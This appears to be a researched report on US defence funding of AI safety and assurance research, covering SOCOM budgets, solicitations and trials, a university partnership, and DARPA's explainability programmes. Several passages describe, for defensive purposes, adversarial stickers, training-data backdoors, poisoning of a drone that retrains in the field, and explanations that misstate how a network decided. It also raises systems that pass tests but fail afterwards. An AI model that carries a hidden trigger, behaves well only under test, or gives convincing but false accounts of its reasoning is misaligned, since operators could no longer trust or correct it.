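# Military and intelligence funding of AI safety research in the United States, and the part played by Special Operations Command

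## What is military-funded AI safety research, and how does the money reach a university?

The U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) and U.S. intelligence agencies pay universities and companies for research that makes AI systems easier to understand and control, and harder to attack. Researchers outside the military often call this work AI safety. DoD, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, includes U.S. Special Operations Command (SOCOM), the joint command for special forces. SOCOM funds some of this research and has its own budget for developing and buying technology.

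Researchers and defence officials use different words for overlapping things. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing unintended harm, whether because they malfunction or because a capable system might pursue a goal other than the one its developers meant to give it. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, treats interpretability as the part of AI safety that explains, in terms a person can follow, why a system does what it does. Some interpretability methods start from a network's internal computations, while others use only its behaviour.

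Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working correctly while someone deliberately attacks it. An attack can begin during training, when someone plants a backdoor, or trojan, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular input later triggers. AI assurance is the military's usual term for evidence that a system will behave as required in use. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds fixed-term research programmes for the military, also uses the term AI control for techniques that make a system reliably carry out human intent and stay within set bounds.

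### One classifier, two descriptions

Suppose a company trains an image classifier to identify military vehicles in drone photographs. The classifier is right on 97% of the photographs that the company held back from training.

A safety researcher would ask what the network learned. Perhaps most of the tanks in the training photographs stood on dirt and most of the buses on asphalt. The network could then score well by classifying the ground, and the held-back photographs would not reveal this because they come from the same collection. Training rewards any feature that predicts the label, including ones the designers did not have in mind, so researchers have to detect such features from the network's internals or behaviour. Safety researchers worry that much more capable systems might likewise behave well in every test for reasons that stop holding afterwards.

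A military buyer would ask whether a classifier can still tell a tank from a school bus over a town that wasn't in its training data, and whether it can do so when an enemy is trying to fool it. Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's information innovation office, gave almost the same example in *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), the transcript of an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank. He explained that an attacker who knows the algorithm can sometimes compute a pattern, print it as a sticker and put it on a tank, and the classifier may then report a school bus or nothing at all.

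The dirt-and-asphalt question is an interpretability problem, and the sticker is a robustness problem. If a supplier of training photographs had taught the network to ignore any vehicle with a certain painted mark, that would be a backdoor. Assurance is the evidence a commander relies on to decide whether to use the classifier anyway. The researcher's and the buyer's aims overlap, but the researcher wants a method that works on networks in general, while the buyer cares about one classifier on one drone and might be content with a long test campaign that taught the researcher very little.

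The Federation of American Scientists' memo gives a reason for the military to fund the researcher's version of safety. It cites a warning from the federal National Security Commission on AI, which reported in 2021, that if AI systems fail in unpredictable and damaging ways, leaders will not adopt them and operators will not use them. This argument is as much about getting AI into use as about preventing harm.

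### Who pays

The government set up DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Its programme managers serve limited terms and come up with most of the ideas for programmes. Turek estimated in 2024 that about 70% of the agency's programmes involved AI, machine learning or autonomy in some way, and he summed up his own office's aim as "AI that we can bet our lives on". He said DARPA's work ranges from paying to create a research community around a problem that the military needs solved, to building a capability and getting it to the troops quickly. When his interviewer compared the first kind of work to that of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of academic computer science, Turek agreed only in part. He said DARPA starts from a gap it sees in military capability or understanding, sets out specific problems, and pays researchers to work on them. AI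 Forge, a DARPA effort aimed at universities, is a recent example of this approach.

Each of the older services also has a research office: the Army Research Office, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. They fund professors and university teams, often through broad agency announcements, which are standing public calls that list research interests and invite proposals on them. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) searched 7,187 documents from DoD funding calls issued between 2007 and 2023. Their collection includes annual programmes such as the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative and the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, which supports individual professors. AI is one of many topics in both.

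The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does for the intelligence agencies roughly what DARPA does for the military. Transition is the move of a research result into a system or process that the military uses. Turek called DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office a natural partner for this because it can offer a tool to the whole department. DARPA has already given the office some defences against sticker-style attacks.

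SOCOM funds work that is much closer to use in the field. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists the research budget requests for fiscal year 2027 line by line. SOCOM requests $1.62 billion, of which about $1.44 billion is for upgrading and equipping systems such as aircraft, boats and soldiers' gear. Its request includes $50.9 million for applied research and has no line for basic research. DARPA requests $5.04 billion, including $388 million for basic research.

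NSF is a major source of federal money for university research and has no military mission. It supports basic research and education in engineering and the non-medical sciences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026).

### Three budget categories

DoD divides its research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) budget by type of work into eight categories, coded 6.1 to 6.8. University researchers mostly encounter the first three, which the department groups together as science and technology.

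Code 6.1 covers basic research, which DoD defines, in a fellowship call quoted by Widder and colleagues, as "systematic study directed toward greater knowledge" with no specific application or product in mind. Applied research, 6.2, aims at a recognised military need. Advanced technology development, 6.3, builds and tests things. For the vehicle classifier, a 6.1 project might study why neural networks rely on backgrounds, a 6.2 project might look for a way to detect this in aerial photographs, and a 6.3 project would put the resulting detector on a drone and fly it. The higher codes cover prototypes, full development, management, upgrades to systems already in service, and software pilots. Widder and colleagues argue that the line between 6.1 and 6.2 matters much less morally than academics like to think.

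The sums below come from the Department of War's budget lines, in billions of dollars.

| | FY2025, actual | FY2026, total | FY2027, request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research (6.1) | 2.68 | 2.40 | 2.14 |
| Applied research (6.2) | 6.23 | 7.94 | 6.09 |
| Advanced technology development (6.3) | 9.75 | 17.48 | 17.44 |
| All RDT&E | 143.3 | 210.4 | 343.7 |
| Basic and applied research as a share of the total | 6.2% | 4.9% | 2.4% |

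The last row somewhat overstates the fall in research's share of the total. Of the $343.7 billion for 2027, $124.9 billion is mandatory money that depends on Congress passing another budget reconciliation law, and none of it would go to basic or applied research. Without that money, the share is 3.8%. Still, the request would cut basic research by a fifth from its 2025 level in dollar terms while the total grows. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), science and technology as a whole made up 2.5% of DoD's budget in 2025. Defence experts have recommended a goal of 3%, which Congress has not met since 2005.

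Even a small share of DoD's research budget is a lot of money for a university. *Federal R&D Obligations Increased 4.4% in FY 2024*, from NCSES, the federal statistics centre for science and engineering, puts DoD at $97.9 billion of federal research and development in 2024, half of the government's total. NSF had $7.0 billion, or 4%. Most of DoD's R&D money doesn't go to universities, but nearly half of its basic research money does, $1.56 billion in 2022 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The primer also puts DoD's share of federal funds for university research in computer and information sciences at 46%. Some institutions depend heavily on this money. Widder and colleagues report that Carnegie Mellon University gets 42% of its research funding from DoD.

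### Grants, contracts and other agreements

A broad agency announcement is a call for research proposals. The agreement that the government and the researcher sign afterwards can take several legal forms, and one announcement may allow more than one of them.

| Instrument | Who sets the goal | Does government money reach the researcher? |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The researcher proposes a question within the agency's stated interests, and the agency mostly stays out of the daily work | Yes |
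| Contract | The agency, which is buying defined work for its own use | Yes, against agreed tasks, reports or products |
| Other transaction agreement | The agency and the performer negotiate it, outside most of the usual procurement rules | Yes, often on reaching milestones; the performer sometimes shares the cost |
| Cooperative research and development agreement | A federal laboratory and its partner agree on joint work | No. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but not cash, and the partner may pay the laboratory |
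| Small-business award | The agency publishes a topic, and a company proposes how to tackle it | Yes, to the company; one version requires it to share the work with a research institution |

The government uses a grant to support work that serves some public purpose, and a contract to buy something. A professor might do the same experiments under either, but under a contract the agency can demand the deliverable it paid for, and the professor usually needs its consent to change direction. A third type of agreement, called an "other transaction agreement", exists largely to attract companies that would refuse to accept the government's ordinary accounting and procurement rules.

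The cooperative agreement is the arrangement most likely to mislead readers of press releases, because a university can announce a "partnership" with a military laboratory on trustworthy AI without receiving any military money. The university may still get something valuable, such as access to test ranges or to engineers who know how a system fails in the field. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed broadly similar agreements, under which agencies, AI companies and interpretability groups would jointly attack AI systems meant for high-stakes use and then repair the weaknesses they find.

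A modest amount of military funding reaches universities through small-business awards. DARPA put $130 million into these awards in 2025, and SOCOM put in $42 million. A start-up with an award, often a professor's own, can hire the university for part of the research, and a doctoral student may work on it.

### Following a dollar

Money that Congress appropriates for basic research at DARPA goes into the defence-wide RDT&E account, which covers DARPA and other organisations outside the individual services. Within that account, it goes into a program element, the budget line for a particular activity. In the 2027 request, all of DARPA's basic research is in one program element, "Emerging Opportunities".

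DoD has two years to obligate RDT&E money, that is, to commit it to a specific purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). NCSES finds that one or two years often pass between appropriation and obligation. During that time, a programme manager persuades DARPA's leadership to start a programme on, say, detecting classifiers that rely on the wrong feature. The manager writes a call for proposals that sets out the technical problem, the phases, and how DARPA will measure progress. Teams then form to respond. A typical team might have a defence contractor or research company leading two university groups. Reviewers score the proposals, and DARPA picks a few.

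DARPA's money counts as obligated only when the agency signs an agreement with the lead organisation, called the prime contractor. The prime keeps part of the money for its own engineers and for managing the team. It passes the rest to a university through a subaward, which includes many of the terms of the prime's own agreement. The university then deducts overhead. If its rate is 50% of direct costs, a third of the money it receives goes to buildings and administration. The remainder pays for computing time, some of the professor's salary, and the stipend and tuition of a doctoral student, who might spend the year testing whether a neural network's output depends on the tank in an image or on the dirt around it.

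The professor reports the student's results to the prime contractor, which includes them in its own report to the programme manager. The programme manager uses these reports, often together with tests by a separate evaluation team, to decide who continues into the next phase. When one of the service research offices awards a grant, it pays the university directly, without a prime contractor, and the professor reports to one programme officer.

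### How much of it is AI safety?

DoD does publish a figure for AI as a whole, though a loose one. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026) gives a 2027 request of $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control combined. Of this, $46.0 billion is for a "sovereign AI Arsenal", meaning large-scale computing infrastructure over several years. That money depends on the same reconciliation law, which Congress had not yet passed. Another $6.8 billion would go to fitting existing AI into military platforms and office work, and $2.3 billion to two command-and-control systems. Research and development on AI itself would get $2.2 billion, less than 4% of the total. All of these figures are requests, and Congress had still not passed the defence appropriations act when the Congressional Research Service reviewed congressional action on the 2027 budget later in the year.

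That breakdown has no entry for safety, and no science and technology line for the Army, DARPA or SOCOM has AI safety in its title. A search for the word "safety" in the defence-wide budget lines finds aviation safety and a $2.1 million item for safety management at the Missile Defense Agency. Some government office may keep a tally of AI safety spending, but it would be hard to compile one from the published budget.

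Budget line titles are part of what makes this funding hard to trace. Until 2025 DARPA had an applied research line for information and communications technology. Since then its applied research has been listed under titles like "Warfighting Performance" and "Access and Awareness", which could cover almost anything. The Army had three lines with artificial intelligence in the title, worth $68 million together in 2026, and the 2027 request includes no money for any of them. The work may have moved to other lines or stopped, but we can't tell which from the titles. Classified programmes, which have no descriptive titles, make up $58.7 billion of the request, about a sixth.

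Accounting also differs between sources. The government has no central research budget, and the Congressional Research Service notes that agencies report their research activities inconsistently. DoD's codes do not match the categories others use, so the department uses conversion tables, or crosswalks, to report its spending to the White House budget office and NSF (Sargent, 2022, *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)*). The official research and development statistics exclude DoD's upgrades to fielded systems and its software pilots, which is largely why DoD can show both $97.9 billion of research and development and $144.4 billion of RDT&E in 2024. The statistics exclude the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency entirely.

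Even with perfect spending records, someone would have to decide what counts as AI safety research. If 70% of DARPA's programmes involve AI, many of them presumably include some work on making it reliable. A drone programme, for example, may spend a tenth of its budget on finding out when the vision system fails. Analysts could reasonably disagree about whether that tenth is AI safety research or ordinary engineering.

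Federal agencies together obligated $1.44 billion for computer and information science research at universities in 2024, according to NCSES's *Federal obligations for research performed at higher education institutions*. If DoD's share was still near the 46% given in the 2024 primer, the military paid for about $660 million of it. That is a rough upper bound on military funding of AI safety research at universities, because it covers all of computer science, and AI safety on any definition is only a part. The figure does omit a little relevant work done in engineering and mathematics departments, and it may leave out money that reaches a university through a company's subaward.

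## What does Special Operations Command fund that bears on AI safety?

SOCOM has no publicly named programme for AI safety research. It spends most of its AI money on tools that special forces could use within a few years, and it tests some of them before buying. That testing and an occasional contract requirement overlap with what safety researchers study. The clearest case of AI assurance research near SOCOM is at the University of South Florida in Tampa, where the command is based, but the university's announced partner in that research is a defence contractor rather than SOCOM.

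### How SOCOM buys research

SOCOM was created in 1987 and has some of the legal powers of a military department, which let it buy equipment that only special forces need. *Introduction to USSOCOM & SOF AT&L*, a slide presentation by Breede, the command's deputy director for acquisition, gives the 2026 budget of its science and technology directorate. Five research areas share $114 million. The largest, at $31 million, covers troops' health and performance, including brain injuries. Sensors and battlefield awareness get $25 million, and communications and computing get $21 million. The slides seem to put AI in a cross-cutting group with drone teamwork, communications and logistics. That group gets $48 million, which is apparently already counted within the five areas.

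A university team that wanted SOCOM to fund interpretability research would probably start with the command's broad agency announcement, *BAA for Advancement of Technologies for Use by Special Operations Forces* (2025). SOCOM first posted it in 2020 and has since extended it to December 2030. The legal authorities it cites cover basic research, but the directorate has no basic research budget, and the command wants capabilities that can reach troops within five to seven years. In the 2023 version, SOCOM asked for projects costing $3 million to $15 million over two to five years. A project could begin with little more than a worked-out concept but was supposed to end with a prototype that had worked in realistic conditions.

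Strahan (2025), in *Science & Technology Deep Dive*, explains how the directorate reviews proposals. Applicants first send a quad chart, a one-page summary in four boxes. The official in charge of the relevant research area classifies the idea as disruptive or incremental. SOCOM's component commands, such as the Army's special operations command, rank the disruptive ideas. The offices that buy SOCOM's equipment compare the incremental ones with their own upgrade plans. SOCOM then asks some applicants for a white paper and repeats the review. Each round takes 30 days.

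So the people who would use or buy a product judge the proposal twice. This is sensible for equipment such as radios, but it would disadvantage a proposal for a general method of explaining how neural networks work, because the method would not by itself fill a gap that a unit had reported. In Strahan's chart of the wider process, a review of relevance also comes before any check that the technology works.

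SOCOM also has faster ways to buy. In February, USSOCOM (2026) opened a two-year call for commercial technology, though companies can respond only when the command posts a specific request under it. Companies can also describe their products on Vulcan, a website where officials look for technology and may refer companies to a field trial, a contract or a cooperative research agreement, which may not provide government money. In October the command made an other transaction agreement with Smack Technologies for an AI prototype to improve joint military campaigning, as Vincent reported in *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026).

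These purchases fit the command's stated priorities. In a 2026 briefing for companies, it listed autonomous systems, resilient communications and brain health among its acquisition focus areas, and said the work should be "AI Enabled". AI safety was not on the list. A SOCOM programme manager told Defense One that special operations units already use generative AI "heavily" for allocating resources and deploying forces (*Smaller, easier, smarter*, 2026). They now want tools that work at the front without a connection to a data centre. According to Small Wars Journal's *SOF at the Edge* (2026), SOCOM's commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, told senators in April that continued research spending in areas such as AI and autonomous systems was critical to keeping special forces' technological edge.

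### The AI section of July 2025

SOCOM revises its announcement about once a year. The 2023 version attracted attention for the command's interest in using deepfakes, and The Intercept published it as *U.S. SOCOM Procurement Document Announcing Desire to Utilize Deepfakes* (2023). MeriTalk reported that in October 2024 SOCOM added a section on "collaborative autonomy", in which several drones or other robots share data and use it to decide where to go and what to do. That amendment, USSOCOM (2024), also set the goal of a "hyper-enabled force", whose information systems help troops understand a situation and decide faster.

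On 28 July 2025, SOCOM posted Amendment 7, which added a section called "Advanced Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence". DefenseScoop's *SOCOM adds new advanced AI capabilities to tech wish list* quotes the section's main items, which mostly concern unmanned systems.

| What SOCOM asked for | What it is | Capability or assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI | Software that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, without a person directing each one | Capability |
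| Vision-language-action models | Neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, and produce movements for a robot or drone | Capability |
| Neural radiance fields | Networks that reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from photographs, here to help with navigation | Capability |
| Generative AI for simulation and data augmentation | Models that make artificial scenes and images, mainly for training other models | Mostly capability, though testers could use the scenes too |
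| Target recognition with refinement and retraining in the field | Software that finds and identifies targets, and updates itself on new data after deployment | Capability, and it makes assurance harder |
| Machine learning operations | Tools and routines for managing data and for training, validating and monitoring models | Partly assurance |

Only the last item directly concerns evidence that a model works. Even there, validation often means a test on held-back data, and the vehicle classifier that had learned to recognise dirt and asphalt would pass that test. Monitoring could catch the mistake later if someone on the ground found out what the vehicles were and reported it.

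Retraining in the field is the most interesting item for safety. Suppose testers run a drone's classifier on 5,000 photographs and approve it. The drone then spends a week over an unfamiliar town and retrains its classifier on the images it collects. The new model may be better suited to the town, but it's no longer the model the testers approved. If the drone labels those images with its own predictions, it may also train on its mistakes and become more confident in them. An enemy who understood the process could drive specially painted vehicles past the drone to influence what it learned, perhaps to plant a backdoor.

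To reduce these risks, the drone could carry a fixed set of test images, check every new version against them, and go back to the old version if the new one did worse. Engineers could also require a person to approve each update. SOCOM's request for validation and monitoring would allow either, but the published wording doesn't link validation or monitoring to the retraining. Officials did explicitly require well-defined interfaces and open standards, so that different companies' products would work together.

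Amendment 7 is the latest version in web search results. Strahan's slides list the third quarter as the regular time for updates, so SOCOM may have issued another amendment in 2026.

A more specific request followed in December, when USSOCOM (2025) invited companies and researchers to bring agentic AI to a trial planned for April 2026 at Avon Park Air Force Range in Florida. The command listed about ten interests, including teamwork between people and machines, and software that runs on small, low-power computers. One of them, "Metrics and Accuracy Assessment", is recognisably about assurance. The command said it would choose participants for their technology's potential to increase special forces' capabilities, its maturity and its relevance. The request came with a safety guide meant to protect people at the range from injury. The guide's specific data requirements cover lasers, explosives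 and radio transmitters, so they wouldn't cover an agent that pursued the wrong goal unless it was also a physical hazard.

### Testing what companies offer

SOCOM looks for much of its new technology through SOFWERX, an unclassified forum in Tampa where companies present their products to special operations officials. On 29 and 30 October 2025, SOFWERX held an event to find computer vision software that could detect and classify objects for all of SOCOM's unmanned systems. According to SOFWERX's *Computer Vision Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems Assessment Event*, the organisers chose 12 of 100 submissions. Forty-three people from the 12 organisations presented online to eight government representatives.

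SOCOM's evaluators then gave the companies more information so they could adapt their models, ran the models through a government test process, and planned to present the findings to the companies. They expected to make a final choice in early January 2026. This is assurance work, since the government tested the models itself instead of relying on the sellers' reports. The public summary doesn't give scores or list what the evaluators measured, so outside researchers can't learn from it which kinds of model failed or why. The evaluators may have tried unfamiliar terrain or printed stickers, or they may only have checked accuracy on ordinary images.

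Another SOFWERX event that week, on software-defined radios, led to an agreement only about ten weeks after it began. SOFWERX (2026) recorded 15 submissions and four presentations. By mid-November the organisers had picked two companies to work together, and the agreement followed on 5 January.

SOCOM also helped organise Crucible 2, a trial of autonomous systems scheduled for June 2026 at Camp Blanding, Florida. DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office received 133 submissions and selected 25 companies, including Anduril, Palantir and Shield AI, as Jamison reported in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (2026). The office planned to give all 25 contracts for further work, though some would only watch the trial and not demonstrate their systems. It said the aim was to advance autonomy while keeping human oversight of operations. No results from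 the trial seem to be public, so it's hard to tell what the human overseers could see or stop.

Breede, an official at the command, says autonomy creates a problem of trust. In Taylor (2026), *Contested RF world demands new approach to UAS trust, USSOCOM official says*, he describes machines that must work without any radio link, so their operators have to trust them to carry out a mission unseen and then report what happened. He calls this a psychological and institutional challenge as well as a technical one, because the military has spent 20 years getting used to constant connections.

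When someone asked Breede what technology SOCOM needed most urgently, he named a way to put a capability such as target recognition on many different machines without building it specially for each, not a way to establish that trust. Such portability would be useful, but it would also require more testing. A classifier that performs well with a camera high above a road may do badly on a small boat, where vehicles appear from the side and through spray, so a good result on one machine would be only weak evidence about the other.

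SOCOM may soon have far more autonomous systems to assess. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, as Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Two weeks later, a Pentagon official said that DAWG, a DoD group for autonomous systems that SOCOM has managed since 2025, would become part of a new SOCOM task force. The task force is supposed to help set up the new command, which still needs approval from Congress. According to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*, which relays reporting by Breaking Defense, the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $55 billion on DAWG, but Congress has not approved the money. No public plan sets aside a thousandth of this sum for assurance research, though that amount would exceed SOCOM's whole 2027 request for applied research.

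### A request for explanations

Burke, who manages SOCOM's small-business programme, reports in *USSOCOM SBIR/STTR Transition* that it had $45 million for awards in 2025, slightly more than the figure in DoD's budget tables. The programme had 57 new or continuing awards. Burke says that 40% of its second-phase projects go on to the third phase, when a company tries to get its product into use, and that this is the highest rate in DoD.

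The closest thing to interpretability in SOCOM's published small-business topics is *Human Machine Teaming for Reduction of Operator Cognitive Load*, from 2022. SOCOM asked for software that would take over some of an operator's thinking and give answers or recommendations. Each answer had to have an expiry time, because battlefield information goes out of date, and the software had to "reveal how the machine derived the answer(s) in a rapidly digestible fashion". A company had at most a year to build a prototype and demonstrate it in a realistic setting.

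How hard it is to explain a recommendation accurately depends on the software. A program that recommends a route by applying written rules to a map can list the rules it used to get the answer. A neural network has no such list, and it might produce a short, convincing explanation that doesn't match its internal computation. Much of interpretability research is about finding out whether the two match. SOCOM told the company to test the prototype against all the requirements, but it set no measure of whether the explanations were accurate. Its overall goal was to reduce the operator's mental load without hurting performance on the mission. A convincing explanation might achieve that more easily than an accurate one, at least until the software made a serious mistake.

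### Links with universities

In 2021, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a six-week online course on AI for about 300 SOCOM participants. The idea came out of a 2019 visit by General Richard Clarke, then SOCOM's commander. MIT News' *A unique collaboration with US Special Operations Command* describes lessons on robustness, including image changes that people can't see but that mislead a classifier, and a driving system that fails when road signs are vandalised. Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist known for research on such attacks, was one of the teachers. Sertac Karaman, one of the organisers, told participants that some existing technology was "quite fragile". The course probably made some officers more careful buyers, but it was teaching, and MIT's account mentions no research grant.

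Shephard Media's *USSOCOM seeks academic research partnership* describes a request from SOCOM for a longer-term partner, a university within two hours' travel of its headquarters that would do applied research and advanced technology development. In early 2020, perhaps as a result of that search, SOCOM signed a five-year contract with the Institute of Applied Engineering at the University of South Florida, which is in the same city as the headquarters.

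The contract was worth up to $85 million, according to the University of South Florida's *USF Engineering Institute Awarded Contract with U.S. Special Operations Command*. SOCOM pays for individual projects by issuing task orders. The university listed autonomous systems, cybersecurity and data analytics among the possible fields. For the first tasks, SOCOM asked for interns and sandwich-sized satellites, the dean of engineering said in FOX 13's *USF, SOCOM partner for $85-million deal that may benefit Americans on battlefield*.

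SOCOM has since renewed the contract and funded more than 80 projects, according to Meketa in *USF secures contract with U.S. Army, strengthening collaboration with Department of Defense*. The Army contract in that title is separate, though also worth up to $85 million. The SOCOM projects the university has publicly described include research on brain injuries in service members and a road map for improving combat capabilities over the next five to ten years. The SOCOM contract also paid for more than 950 student internships and a laboratory where engineers build prototypes quickly. None of the named projects is about AI safety, but most of the 80 have no public description, and the contract would allow a task order to test an autonomous system.

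### The By Light agreement

The university's most relevant AI research comes under a different agreement, a partnership formed in 2026 with By Light, a defence contractor that builds simulations and AI systems. *USF and By Light formalize partnership to advance trusted AI* (Meketa) does not mention SOCOM or any sum of money.

In one project on automated target recognition, researchers are adding safeguards intended to help a system tell valid targets from protected entities, which would normally include ambulances and hospitals. The safeguards are also meant to measure how confident the system should be. The researchers use formal methods, meaning they try to prove mathematically how a system will behave instead of only testing it on examples.

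The university doesn't explain which proofs its researchers are attempting, but one common kind might start with a photograph that the classifier correctly labels as an ambulance. The proof covers every version of the photograph in which no pixel becomes more than 2% brighter or darker. There are too many versions to test one by one, so a program calculates limits on what each layer of the network could produce for any of them. The limits for the last layer include the lowest possible score for "ambulance" and the highest possible score for "tank". If that ambulance score is higher than that tank score, no change of that size can make the classifier label the photograph as a tank.

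Such a proof is stronger than a test, but it covers only the set of images the researchers defined. A sticker changes a few pixels by a lot, so it needs a separate proof. A photograph of a different ambulance, half hidden by a tree, also lies outside the set. Nobody knows how to define the set of all possible pictures of ambulances, so nobody can prove that a network will recognise every one.

Another approach is to leave the network alone and put a simpler program around it. The program might refuse to mark any target within 200 metres of a listed hospital, whatever the network's output. Engineers can prove that such a program follows its rule, since it's ordinary code. But the protection depends on the list, which won't include a field hospital set up yesterday. A commander would need to know which type of guarantee the system has.

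In a second project, By Light simulates large amounts of training data, with different kinds of weather and disrupted communications, because real examples are scarce. The university's researchers check whether the simulations are sound and whether systems trained on them perform reliably. The dirt-and-asphalt problem can recur here. If simulated tanks have slightly sharper edges than simulated buses, a network may learn to tell them apart by their edges, and only tests on real photographs will reveal the error.

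The researchers are also developing ways for unmanned vehicles to keep operating safely when they lose GPS. Without it, a vehicle has to estimate its position from other evidence, such as camera images and its own movements, and small errors can add up. To operate safely, it should detect when its estimate is too uncertain to continue.

By Light's chief executive, Bob Donahue, described the university's research as the assurance "required to deploy these technologies in high-stakes environments". The Federation of American Scientists gave the same reason for funding safety in its memo. Some of this research could help SOCOM, which is interested in target recognition and in drones that work without outside signals. But no public document shows that SOCOM pays for it, and the university's separate contract with the command isn't evidence that it does.

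### What a public search can miss

Searches of the acknowledgements in research papers found no interpretability or robustness study that credits SOCOM, though they found studies with other military sponsors. For example, *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021) credits the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering for funding provided through an Air Force contract with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The searches could have missed SOCOM funding provided this way if the acknowledgement named only the contract. They also did not cover USAspending, the government's database of contracts and grants, which could list a relevant SOCOM award.

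Keyword searches can include irrelevant SOCOM work and miss relevant work. HigherGov's *IRONWALKER* lists a 2026 SOCOM small-business topic under "Trusted AI and Autonomy", a DoD modernisation priority. The topic covers portable equipment for making spare parts in the field, with AI to guide the operator. A search for "trusted AI" would therefore wrongly include this topic as safety research and miss the 2022 request for explanations, which SOCOM filed under human-machine teaming.

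Some safety work may also be part of larger purchases. A company that sells SOCOM a drone might spend months studying when the drone's vision system fails, but the contract would still be for a drone. DARPA pays for a separate team to attack AI systems that the military already uses. SOCOM has announced nothing comparable, though it could have a similar team inside one of its equipment offices.

SOCOM presumably also funds more secret work than most research funders do. The command has accepted classified proposals under its broad agency announcement, which included a classified annex until May 2021.

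## What have defence programmes on explanation and assurance produced?

Other parts of DoD have openly funded the kind of research missing from SOCOM's public record. Since 2017 that research has produced several ways of explaining an AI system's answers, software for testing claims about language models, and a good deal of data on how soldiers treat armed robots. It hasn't produced a way to guarantee what a large neural network will do. DARPA's two programmes aimed most directly at that goal, AI Quantified and CLARA, are recent, and neither seems to have public results from its own tests yet.

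### Explainable AI, 2017 to 2021

Early AI programs mostly reasoned by explicit logical rules and could print the steps behind their conclusions. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, write that these printouts fell short of what users needed and that the programs were too brittle for the real world. Neural networks handled data such as photographs much better, but they produced no readable steps. DARPA launched its Explainable AI programme in May 2017 to regain explanations without losing the accuracy of neural networks.

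Gunning and Aha drew the problem as a graph of accuracy against explainability. Deep neural networks were at one end, accurate but hard to explain. Decision trees, which classify things through a series of simple questions, were at the other. The graph was "notional", meaning that nobody had measured the points on it. The trade-off was a starting assumption of the programme, and how far it holds depends on the task. A short decision tree may do as well as a network if the inputs are a vehicle's length, weight and speed, but it almost certainly won't if they are a million pixels.

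DARPA backed three strategies for making AI systems explainable. Some teams changed the network so that its internal features would match things people recognise, such as wheels or gun barrels. Others used models that are easier to read, such as lists of rules with probabilities attached. In the third strategy, model induction, teams experimented on a system without looking inside it.

Suppose the classifier that had learned to recognise dirt and asphalt gives a photograph a 93% chance of showing a tank. In model induction, a program could cover one part of the photograph at a time and run the classifier again. The chance falls to 90% with the turret covered and to 35% with the dirt covered. After a few hundred such trials, the program fits a simple formula that gives each part of the picture a weight, and the dirt gets the largest. This gives the operator good evidence that the answer depended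 on the ground, but the formula is only an approximation and may not hold for the next photograph.

Gunning and Aha also mention training a second network to write explanations in words, much as networks caption images, without identifying the features that the first network used. For the same photograph, it might write that the vehicle has tracks and a turret, which would accurately describe a tank but misstate how the classifier reached its answer. SOCOM's 2022 request for quickly digestible explanations did not rule out the same mistake.

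One team, led by the company Charles River Analytics, tried to avoid it by looking inside the network for concepts that users had chosen. The team added or removed each concept, recorded how the output changed, and built a model of cause and effect from the results. A team led by the University of California, Berkeley, planned to demonstrate its explanations on simulated driving and the strategy game StarCraft II. It also wanted to choose each explanation according to what the user already believed.

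DARPA decided that it could not score explanations automatically and would have to test them on people. The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the work of 11 development teams, and a twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation. The experiments had four conditions:

- the new system with its explanations switched off
- the new system with full explanations
- the new system with some parts of the explanations removed
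- a leading conventional system that gave no explanations

Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the explanations. The last condition shows whether the designers gave up accuracy to get them. Researchers asked people whether the explanations were clear and useful, and also tested what people had learned. They could, for instance, show someone a new photograph and ask what the classifier would answer. Testing matters because people can be very satisfied with an explanation that teaches them nothing. The researchers also measured how well people did their task with the system's help, and whether they trusted it when they should.

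In the first phase, each team chose its own test problem and ran its own experiment from a common template. This was sensible because the methods varied so much, but a buyer can't tell which method is better by comparing good results on a strategy game with good results on questions about images.

The first formal evaluations took place in autumn 2018. When the programme ended, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reviewed its successes and failures in *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*. Two of the four authors worked at DARPA and one at the Naval Research Laboratory, so this was largely the programme's account of itself.

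DARPA still treats explainability as an unsolved problem. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026), a briefing for researchers who might apply to the newer programme, lists "weak explainability" among the disadvantages of machine learning. AI Forge, DARPA's effort for universities, now also includes challenges on interpretability.

### AI Quantified: what a benchmark score leaves out

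DARPA announced the AI Quantified programme in 2024 because it wants mathematical guarantees of what generative AI can and cannot do. These guarantees would cover answers a system has not yet given, whereas an explanation is usually about an answer it has already given. Patrick Shafto, the programme's manager, argued in DARPA (2024) that the problem is fundamentally mathematical.

The usual way to judge a language model is to give it a benchmark, a fixed set of questions, and report the percentage it gets right. DARPA's *AIQ* compares this to giving a person a quiz, and says there is no reason to expect the same answers if someone rewords the questions.

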